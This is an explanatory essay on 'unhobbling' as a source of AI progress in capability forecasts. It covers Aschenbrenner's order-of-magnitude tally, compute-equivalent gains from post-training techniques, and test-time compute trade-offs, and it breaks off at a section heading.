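# Unhobbling as a Category of AI Progress in Capability Forecasts

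## What forecasters mean by unhobbling

Unhobbling is a term in AI forecasting for improvements that come from removing a handicap on an existing AI model, rather than from training a bigger or more efficient one. For example, a language model that has to answer a hard maths problem immediately will often get it wrong. The same model may get it right, without any retraining, if it is instructed to write out the steps first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named these gains in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He treated them as a third source of AI progress, roughly as large as either computing power or better training algorithms. Whether he was right is disputed.

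### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The research institute Epoch AI, whose estimates Aschenbrenner uses, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-3 (2020) at about 3 × 10²³. Because such figures are awkward to compare, forecasters use orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three (the square root of ten). GPT-3 used roughly 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, a little under two OOMs.

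A developer can also get more out of each operation by changing the model's design or training procedure so that a new model matches the old one with less compute. This saving is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. For example, a method that needs a third of the FLOP for the same performance is three times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. If a laboratory uses 10 times as much compute for its next model and a training method that is 3 times as efficient, the result should be about as good as a model trained by the old method with 30 times the compute. In OOMs the multiplication becomes addition, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is most of the unit's appeal. A forecaster can estimate each contribution separately, add them up, and compare the total with an earlier jump whose results are known.

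All of this relies on scaling laws, the empirical finding that performance rises fairly predictably with training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) cite scaling laws as their reason for using training compute as a stand-in for general capability. But scaling laws describe training runs, and they leave open how much people can do with a model after the main run.

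### Base models and post-training

Pre-training is the first, very large training run, and it produces a base model. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its post-training team at the time, described both pre-training and post-training in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text from the web. The resulting base model can imitate almost any kind of web page, but it is not very convenient to use. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Post-training narrows this range of behaviour until the model acts as an assistant, training it to produce text that people find useful rather than text that resembles the web.

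Post-training can draw on much of what the base model has already learned. Schulman told Patel that a model will behave sensibly in Spanish even if its post-training examples are all in English. He also recalled that ChatGPT would at first claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things were enough to fix the problem, even for abilities the examples never mentioned. These are one insider's recollections, not published experiments, but they help explain why people in the field came to think that base models have abilities they do not show by default.

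### Why split progress into sources

Forecasters can extend a trend only if they know what drives it. Suppose the best score on a programming test doubles in a year. The same rise can lead to different forecasts, depending on its cause. If the score doubled because training compute grew tenfold, the next doubling depends on whether developers can get enough money, chips and electricity for another tenfold increase. If it doubled because developers let the model run its own code and read the error messages, the next doubling depends on whether similar improvements remain to be found.

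By the end of 2023 researchers had measured the growth of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency in some detail, but Davidson and colleagues pointed out that forecasters had paid little attention to improvements made after a model's initial training. They also saw a problem for governance, because many more people can add to a model's abilities after its release than could have built it. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, which few organisations could afford, whereas fine-tuning for the techniques they surveyed typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. A safety test on release day may therefore understate what the model will later be able to do. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one known to be dangerous.

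### Aschenbrenner's definition

Aschenbrenner defines unhobbling as "fixing obvious ways in which models are hobbled by default", which unlocks latent capabilities and gives models tools. He treats it as one of two kinds of algorithmic progress. "Within-paradigm" improvements yield better base models and act as multipliers on compute, as in the threefold example above. Unhobbling is the other kind, which he calls "paradigm-expanding" or "application-expanding". It unlocks what a base model can already do, often with a fraction of the compute used for pre-training. A rough test is whether the system gets better while the base model stays the same. On his account, the original handicap comes from pre-training, in which the model builds rich internal representations of the world but uses them only to predict the next token of random internet text.

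He lists six kinds of unhobbling, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He credits RLHF with making ChatGPT useful to ordinary people. The list also includes chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Another item is context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, which grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He also includes further post-training, which OpenAI used to keep improving GPT-4 after its release.

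The remaining item is scaffolding. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools and calls it repeatedly. In a simple scaffold, the program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request, such as a web search. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output marks the task as finished or the program runs out of budget. Scaffolds can also split the work among copies of the model, with one drafting a plan, another generating solutions and another checking them for flaws. A scaffold of this kind turns a language model into an agent, a system that makes decisions and takes actions toward a goal.

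These six work in different ways. A chain-of-thought prompt or a scaffold leaves the model unchanged, while RLHF and further post-training alter it with relatively little compute. Context length fits the category worst, because developers often have to build it into the model from the start, and Aschenbrenner calls more context "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", which is how he describes the other category. The six are grouped together on the judgement that the model already had the ability and needed only a way to use it. That is easier to accept for chain of thought, which does seem to let a model use what it has, than for a web browser, which supplies facts the model never had.

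The gains from unhobbling can also depend on model size. Chain-of-thought prompting works only on models above a certain size, and it tends to help larger models more. Davidson and colleagues note this pattern but do not try to quantify it. If the value of an unhobbling depends on the size of the model, adding up OOMs from separate sources is at best an approximation.

### Overhang and time horizon

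In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected most of the gains from unhobbling to be still to come. Models that summer had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, and mostly answered without thinking first. He described a "test-time compute overhang". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training, and an overhang is ability that existing models have but people have not yet drawn out. He reasoned that if a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, GPT-4's few hundred tokens of useful reasoning were equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and a model that could keep reasoning for millions of tokens would do the equivalent of months of thinking.

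Patel had asked Schulman a similar question a few weeks earlier, about how models would get from five minutes of coherent work to tasks that take a person an hour, then a week, then a month. Forecasters have since begun to measure this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes itself. Time horizons matter to the argument about unhobbling because they depend on the scaffold and tools as well as the model, so an increase does not by itself show which of them improved.

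### Earlier names for the same thing

The idea of unhobbling predates the term. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Clark meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what the model could do, and that the public would find out over the following years. Evaluators use a related term, elicitation, for drawing out what a model can do.

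In *Scale, schlep, and systems*, an October 2023 post on their blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper divided the progress of language models into "scale" and "schlep". Scale was training compute and how efficiently it was used. Schlep, a Yiddish-derived word for tedious labour, was everything else, including prompting, fine-tuning, tools, fact-checking steps, and the ordinary software engineering needed to make a product. They thought scale had contributed far more until then, but that schlep alone would bring major economic change within a decade even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4. Their example was ChatGPT, which used the same basic technology as the earlier InstructGPT and differed mainly in presentation. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months, while InstructGPT had only a small following of researchers.

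That makes schlep a wider category than unhobbling, but the word's meaning has since shifted. Aschenbrenner uses it to mean the work a firm does to fit AI into its routines, and he contrasts it with unhobbling. He thought agents that could join a company like a remote employee might arrive before firms had finished integrating the weaker models.

The closest forerunner is the "post-training enhancement" of Davidson and colleagues, from December 2023. They define it as a technique that improves a model after its initial training, and sort the examples into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare these techniques, they introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses the improvement from each as a multiple of training compute. They also mention "post-deployment enhancements", a narrower term that Anderljung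 and colleagues had used earlier that year. Their examples overlap heavily with Aschenbrenner's, and both lists include RLHF, chain of thought, tools and scaffolds. The main difference is that "enhancement" describes adding something to a model, while "unhobbling" implies that the model already had the ability and something was blocking it, a claim central to several later disagreements.

The earliest public use of "unhobbling" in the available record dates from 4 June 2024, though the word may have appeared earlier elsewhere. Aschenbrenner's essays, published that day, introduce it as "what I'll call 'unhobbling'", as if coining the term. Cotra and Piper do not use it. It is also absent from the Schulman interview of 15 May 2024, although much of that conversation is about the same subject, and Schulman describes the many small gains from post-training as adding up to "a pretty good effective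 compute increase". In Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, also released on 4 June, both men use the word, and Patel does so without explaining it. He mentions dinners at which he, Aschenbrenner and a few other researchers discussed questions for his guests, so the word may already have been in use among them.

### Five views of the category

Aschenbrenner treats unhobbling as a separate source of progress, comparable in size to compute and algorithmic efficiency, and expects it to turn chatbots into agents. Other forecasters count the same gains as part of software progress, meaning all progress from better algorithms and data. Some argue that most of the gains require developers and users to use more compute, in post-training or at test time, so unhobbling is partly another form of scaling. Critics of the metaphor argue that models have real deficits, such as the lack of lasting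 memory, that no small fix will remove. Others look for the missing pieces in firms, which have to make complementary investments in processes, skills, data and software before even a very capable model covers its cost.

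## The case for unhobbling as a third source of progress

Aschenbrenner reached his forecast by adding up orders of magnitude. He estimated how much effective compute had grown in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to earning high marks on school exams, and how much it would grow by the end of 2027. The two estimates were about the same, so he expected a second jump in ability about as large as the first. He therefore thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Unhobbling enters this argument differently from compute and algorithmic efficiency.

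### The tally

By the Epoch AI estimates in Situational Awareness, GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Aschenbrenner puts at 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (Dividing the lowest estimate for GPT-4 by the figure for GPT-2 gives 2,000, so his lower bound is a little high.)

He then adds 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithmic efficiency. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, researchers cut the compute needed for a given performance by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, though with wider error bars. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner allows for as little as 1 because GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, and because OpenAI says it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves closer to two years of algorithmic progress. The total for the first period is 4.5 to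 6 OOMs.

For the second period he thought 2 more OOMs of compute very likely, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs plausible, at a cost of over $100 billion. He expected another 1 to 3 OOMs from efficiency, with a best guess of 2. The total is 3 to 6 OOMs, and his best guess was about 5, a 100,000-fold increase. That is on the optimistic side of his own figures, because the two trends, at 0.5 OOM a year each, add up to 4 OOMs in four years. Reaching 5 would take either the $100 billion cluster or unusually fast algorithmic progress.

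| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | Base model to chatbot, no figure | Chatbot to agent, no figure |

### A source without a number

Aschenbrenner proposes to trace all three sources in units of effective compute, but he never gives a total in OOMs or an annual rate for unhobbling. He calls it "the hardest to quantify" and says its gains are "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as the other two. His graph of past and future progress shows only base models, as he notes in the caption, and his totals are for "base" effective compute, with unhobbling mentioned afterwards as an extra. A reader's summary, *Situational Awareness Summarized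 Part 1*, says he estimates both algorithmic progress and unhobbling in effective compute, but he does this only for algorithmic progress.

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of the sum, so his forecast of 3 to 6 OOMs would stand even if unhobbling contributed nothing. Unhobbling changes the kind of system those OOMs produce. He thinks it would turn a very knowledgeable chatbot into an agent that works like a colleague. His claim about 2027 is that AI will do a researcher's job, which even an expert chatbot does not do. That claim therefore depends heavily on unhobbling, the one source of progress he did not measure.

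Leaving unhobbling out also makes the two periods harder to compare. GPT-2 was a base model, but the GPT-4 that people used had been through RLHF and other post-training, so the jump between them already included a round of unhobbling. Suppose that round was worth 2 OOMs. The full jump would then have been 6.5 to 8 OOMs, and another 5 OOMs of better base models would not match it unless a second round of unhobbling contributed about as much as the first. Aschenbrenner expects a large second round, but without a figure for either round, readers cannot check whether the two jumps are the same size.

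### The evidence that the gains are large

As his first piece of evidence, Aschenbrenner compares a language model without chain of thought to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem instantly. He estimates that chain of thought is equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on maths and reasoning problems.

The analogy is persuasive for problems that take a few minutes, because a model can write sensible steps when asked. It is weaker for problems that take a month, because a person given a month already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and start again. Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that models have had little chance to learn these skills, since hardly anyone has posted a complete record of their thoughts over a month-long project, and that learning them will require "a new kind of training". In that case, giving a model more room will not be enough,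 because it lacks the skills.

He also cites OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, in which human raters liked a small model with RLHF about as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it. RLHF therefore matched a gain of over 2 OOMs in model size, but only as measured by what raters preferred. People can easily prefer a small model that follows instructions to a large one that wanders off topic, even if the small model can't solve harder problems.

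His most striking figures are about programming. SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source projects, and a system solves one if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. Aschenbrenner writes that GPT-4 solves about 2% of the problems, and 14 to 23% with the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent made by the start-up Cognition. These figures do not come from a test of the same model with and without a scaffold. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) does not name the models inside Devin, and its 1.96% baseline is the score of Anthropic's Claude 2, working with a separate program that picked out the files to edit. Contrary Research, in a profile of the company, gives GPT-4's score as 1.7%.

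The 23% has a different problem because it comes from a separate experiment in which Cognition also gave Devin the final unit tests, which decide whether a solution passes. That experiment covered 100 issues, and Cognition calls the result "incomparable" to other scores on the benchmark. With only the code and a description of the issue, Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, or 13.86%. The tests can give away a lot. One requires an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the description.

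Devin scored 13.86%, against a baseline of 1.96%, or 4.80% for Claude 2 when it was told exactly which files to edit. Some of this improvement almost certainly comes from the scaffold. The baseline models had to write a fix in one attempt, while Devin had up to 45 minutes to look through the project, run code and read the errors. In one case, Devin copied a faulty line from the issue description, ran the tests, got errors and corrected the line. Cognition reports that 72% of the successful runs took more than 10 minutes. But Devin may also have used a different model from the baselines, so the comparison cannot show how much a scaffold adds to any one model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring this with a comparison of GPT-4 versions that Aschenbrenner also cites. He notes that GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval. That result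 is cleaner, but HumanEval covers only short, stand-alone functions.

On context length, he claims that a much smaller model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. His source is a Google chart showing how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash predict text as the context grows. Predicting text better is a real improvement, but it is far from doing useful work better. A clearer example is Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a grammar and a dictionary, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same materials. This doesn't fit well with the idea of unlocking what a model can already do, because although the model could already learn from a textbook, all its knowledge of Kalamang came from the text it was given.

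The last item is the improvement of GPT-4 after its release. Its score on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, rose from about 50% to 72%, and its score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 40% to 50%. It also gained nearly 100 points on a leaderboard where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which a 100-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 64% of the time. Aschenbrenner notes that a similar gap separated Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from Claude 3 Opus, which cost about 50 times as much to use. These are big gains in a widely used model. However, the evidence that post-training produced them is a statement by Schulman, who led the post-training team. He was well placed to know, but outsiders could not check that nothing else had changed.

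If single techniques are worth 1 or 2 OOMs, unhobbling would contribute about as much as algorithmic efficiency, which Aschenbrenner credits with 1 to 2 OOMs over the same period. He also cites a survey by Davidson and colleagues for typical gains of 5 to 30 times, which supports the comparison. To match the 3.5 to 4 OOMs from compute, though, the gains from different techniques would have to add together. He measures chain of thought on maths problems, RLHF by raters' preferences and context length by text prediction, so a 10-fold gain on one measure and a 100-fold gain on another do not combine into a 1,000-fold gain.

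His claim that GPT-4's "raw intelligence is (mostly) there" is also hard to test. If every failure of a model counts as hobbling, no failure can count against the claim. Testing it requires naming a handicap in advance, removing it without changing the base model, and measuring the effect.

### Thinking for longer

Longer thinking is the one future unhobbling to which Aschenbrenner attaches a number. He extends his conversion of tokens into human thinking time to several months, assuming a 40-hour working week.

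| Tokens spent on a problem | Equivalent human time | Increase over 2024 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

The arithmetic is roughly right. For example, 30,000 tokens at 100 a minute is five hours. Aschenbrenner reasons that a model could gain as much from the extra time as a person does, even if the intelligence of each token stayed the same. But the table converts only the amount of thinking. A person who spends months on a project also runs experiments, talks to colleagues and remembers what failed in the first week. Aschenbrenner knew that the models of 2024 could not sustain such work. He writes that after a while a model "goes off the rails or gets stuck", and that long context helped models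 much more with reading long texts than with writing them.

He uses board games to estimate how much the extra thinking would help. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The models were trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. An AlphaZero agent first uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. It then uses a tree search to explore what could happen after those moves, and runs the network at each new position, or "node". A larger search uses more test-time compute and usually finds a better move.

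Jones used a search of 64 nodes in training, then varied it from 1 node to 512 when the finished agents played on a 9 × 9 board. He found that for every 10-fold increase in training compute, he could cut test-time compute about 15-fold (about 1.2 OOMs) and get the same strength of play. He had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He thought this was because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

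Aschenbrenner uses the trade-off to estimate how much training extra thinking could replace. If 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking can replace 1 OOM of training, then 4 OOMs of extra thinking can replace 4 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3. He rounds this down to 3 OOMs, which he compares very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On this reasoning, teaching a model to think for months would improve it by about as much as one model generation. He says this follows only if "a similar relationship held" for language models.

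### From Hex to open-ended work

Four OOMs of extra search would not be worth 3 OOMs of training even in Hex, the game the rule comes from. Jones tested search only from 1 to 512 nodes, an increase of 2.7 OOMs. He also found that an agent's strength follows an S-curve as the search grows, so the gains eventually flatten out. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, replicated and extended his experiment and found that the exchange rate changes with the strength of the agent. For weak agents, saving 1 OOM of training compute took a little more than 1.6 OOMs of test-time compute, while for strong agents 1.1 OOMs of test-time compute saved 1.6 OOMs of training. The trade-off disappeared as play approached perfection, and it never spanned more than about 1.6 OOMs on either side.

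Researchers have found similar patterns in other games, but mostly for training. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), agents for Connect Four and Pentago also improve predictably with training compute and network size. That suggests Hex is not unusual among board games, but it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for research projects or office jobs.

Hex is different from those. Its rules are exact, so the search can work out which position follows from each move, and every game ends with a clear winner. The search is also ordinary code written by a programmer, so the agent never has to learn how to use extra nodes, whereas a language model has to learn how to use extra tokens. Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, which is what would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute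 and the highest number won. He treats this as no more than a coincidence for now, but it suggests why search might help so much in a game. Drawing more numbers is useful only if you can tell which is the highest, and in open-ended work it is often hard to tell which of several plans or drafts is best.

Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for language models fit this. For most language tasks, they expected 1 to 2 OOMs of extra test-time compute to save about 1 OOM of training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, they expected 2 to 3 extra OOMs to save about 2. They thought 5 to 6 extra OOMs could save 3 to 4, but only where a system can check answers easily and make many attempts at once. They had seen this only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs, and did not expect many economically important tasks to meet these conditions. They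 thought combining techniques might save up to 2 or 3 OOMs, so Aschenbrenner's figure is at the top of their range for ordinary work.

A more recent test on language models supports the exchange rate that Aschenbrenner used, but only across about one OOM of training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP with models trained with about 10²⁵. The models trained with less compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach the GPQA score that the others reached with about 111,000. He describes this as a difference of 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio is about 14, or roughly 1.2 OOMs, which almost exactly matches Jones's figure. The comparison was not controlled, because the models also differed in age and post-training. Still, the close match is surprising, since Jones's figure came from a board game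 and GPQA tests science questions.

However, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period he looked at. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, so extra thinking never fully made up for less training compute. The value of extra tokens also depended on the task. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second trained with about 9 times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, so no single exchange rate between tokens and training compute fits both benchmarks.

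Other forecasters attach limits to the rule. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that 1 OOM more test-time compute is often worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pre-training, but only "on the current margins". Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly warns that the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few OOMs, and that returns diminish beyond it.

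One of Ruiloba Portilla's findings favours Aschenbrenner. On most benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens than older ones before their scores levelled off. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would learn to use longer thinking, perhaps from a small amount of reinforcement learning that taught them to plan and correct their own errors. So this limit can rise, but raising it takes further training, and Aschenbrenner's estimate of 3 OOMs assumes that models can use all of the extra thinking well.

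### From chatbot to coworker

Longer thinking is one of three changes that Aschenbrenner expected to turn the chatbots of 2024 into something like a remote employee. Another is solving what he calls the onboarding problem. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read any of the company's documents, messages or code. A new employee becomes useful within about a month, and he suggests that a very long context could bring a model up to speed in a similar way. The Kalamang result gives this some support, since the model learned a new subject from reference material, but most of what a new employee learns in a month is not written in a textbook.

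The third change is letting models use a computer. GPT-4 was like a person shut in a box whom you could only text. Developers had begun to teach models to use individual tools, and Aschenbrenner expected that models able to process images as well as text would soon use a whole computer as a person does, joining video calls, sending emails and working in shared documents. He considered this the most straightforward of the three changes. Longer thinking matters here too, because a model that loses track after a few minutes can't do much with a computer.

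With all three in place, he expected that an agent could work on its own for weeks and deliver a finished project. He thought this might not need a base model much better than GPT-4. This is his boldest claim for unhobbling, because it implies that handicaps are the main thing keeping a 2024 model from working like a remote worker. He also expected such agents to cause a "sonic boom" in commercial use.

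He offered Devin as an early glimpse of this future but said he did not know how well it worked in practice. Early results were mixed. ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* describes a test by Carl Brown, a software developer, who repeated a freelance job from Cognition's launch video. He did it himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed. Cognition says in its *Devin annual performance review 2025* that Devin is best at tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Those tasks are much longer than the few minutes that Aschenbrenner credited to GPT-4, and they are the kind of work where Villalobos and Atkinson had expected extra compute to help most.

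Aschenbrenner said his error bars were large. His main worry about base models was data. Developers had already trained their best models on much of the internet, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall if they could not find a way for models to learn more from less data. He also thought unhobbling might not go as far as he expected, leaving the world with "merely expert chatbots", or that a simple fix could release the test-time compute overhang and bring human-level AI sooner than 2027. In an addendum on the 2030s, he added that unhobblings are "likely finite".

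## Measuring the gain in units of training compute

Aschenbrenner gave no total for unhobbling but expressed the gains from individual techniques as multiples of training compute. Such multiples are based on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Davidson and colleagues devised to compare techniques that help with different tasks. Ten extra points on a maths test may not represent the same amount of progress as ten on a general-knowledge quiz, but a forecaster can convert both into the extra pre-training compute needed to produce each gain.

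### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with some amount of compute, C, and measure its performance on a benchmark, p.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same amount of compute, and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solves 40% of a set of problems, and 55% with a code interpreter. If models without an interpreter reach 55% only at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the interpreter has a CEG of 5, or about 0.7 OOMs. The definition assumes that developers use their compute as efficiently as possible, so that C is the least compute that gives p. If the larger model wasted some of its compute, C′ and the CEG are both too high.

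Step 3 is the hard one, because nobody is going to train a huge new model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead used the scores reported in one published paper for each technique. Their simplest approach was to find a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as much, yet Toolformer beat it on questions about facts, maths and dates. Matching Toolformer might have taken a model even larger than GPT-3, so the CEG is "more than 20".

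They estimated how performance rises with compute when the published scores allowed no such comparison, or when they wanted a specific figure rather than a minimum. Usually they assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, k, to the score. If a technique adds d points, its CEG is then 10^(d/k). A technique that adds 10 points on a test where tenfold compute also adds 10 points has a CEG of 10.

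### Two worked examples

One estimate of this gain concerns verifiers, which are second models that rate candidate solutions so that the system can submit the best one. OpenAI researchers at first trained verifiers to predict only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as a success if it happened to end in the right number. In a later experiment, people checked every step of each solution, which gave the verifier more detailed feedback. This method, called process supervision, raised the score on a maths benchmark by about 8 points compared with checking only the answers.

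To convert the 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues used a much larger model from the same experiment. It had about 200 times as much pre-training compute and scored 72% with the older kind of verifier, 20 points above the smaller model's 52%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

This estimate is fairly solid for its kind. The improved score, about 60%, lies between the two scores that fix the line, so the calculation requires no extrapolation. But it measures the gain over an earlier verifier, which was itself an improvement on the plain model. It also leaves out the work of labelling the 800,000 steps the experiment needed, which would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

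The other example is much shakier. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) is a scaffold that lets a model try different sequences of actions, estimate how promising each one is, and use its failures to guide the next attempt. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from different articles, LATS scored 71, compared with 32 for an earlier scaffold called ReAct.

To convert benchmark points into training compute, Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher on HotpotQA with a plain prompt, and they estimated that it took 10 times as much compute to train. If 10 times the compute adds 15 points, a 39-point gain is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute.

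That line has only two data points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the data can't show whether a straight line is the right shape. The calculation also extends the line to 2.6 times the distance between the points, which magnifies small errors. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points instead of 15, the same formula would give a gain of about 90, and if it had been 10 points, about 8,000. The tenfold difference in compute is also a guess, since OpenAI has not published the figures. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain and leave it out of their main table, which lists a gain of more than 10 for LATS, based on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

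### What the survey found

The table shows a selection of their results. The one-time cost is the compute used for fine-tuning as a share of the compute used for pre-training. The running cost is how many times more compute the model needs for each task.

| Type | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | No increase |
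| Tools | WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | No increase |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing a solution | Verifier | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
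| Choosing a solution | Process supervision | About 8 on maths | About 0.001% | No increase over the earlier verifier |
| Better data | Minerva (cleaned science papers) | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | About 10% | No increase |
| Better data | Orca (learning from a larger model) | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | No increase |
| Better data | InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tasks | About 0.3% | No increase |

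Most of the gains are above 5 and some are above 20. Aschenbrenner's range of 5 to 30 times (0.7 to 1.5 OOMs) matches the typical gain that Davidson and colleagues give "for relevant benchmarks" in their summary on Epoch AI's website. Many of the entries are minimums, so 30 is not an upper limit.

The qualifier about relevant benchmarks matters because the gain varies widely between them. Toolformer's gain is more than 20 on factual questions but only about 7 on another set of questions, and it showed no significant improvement in translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Putting solved examples in GPT-3's prompt gave a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, and about 2 on two other benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues also tended to report the larger numbers, because for each benchmark they kept the highest gain among all the pairs of models they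 could compare, unless they had a specific reason to reject a pair. That makes sense for finding the best minimum estimate, but it also favours pairs in which the larger model happened to do badly.

### Gains on a narrow target

InstructGPT has the largest gain in Davidson and colleagues' main table. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then applied RLHF. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning improved the model more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and that RLHF improved it more than a 130-fold increase would have. They multiply the two figures to get 3,900.

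No one could have checked the 3,900 figure directly, because the models in the experiment ranged only from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 130. A model 3,900 times the size of the smallest would have had about 5 trillion. The total therefore depends on the assumption that the gain from the examples would stay the same for models far larger than any the developers tested.

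The measure was also rater preference, which RLHF trains for, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. On ordinary language benchmarks, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3, except on three where the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same training was therefore worth more than 3,900 times the compute, more than 130 times, or little or nothing, depending on which benchmarks a forecaster counts.

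### When more compute hardly helps

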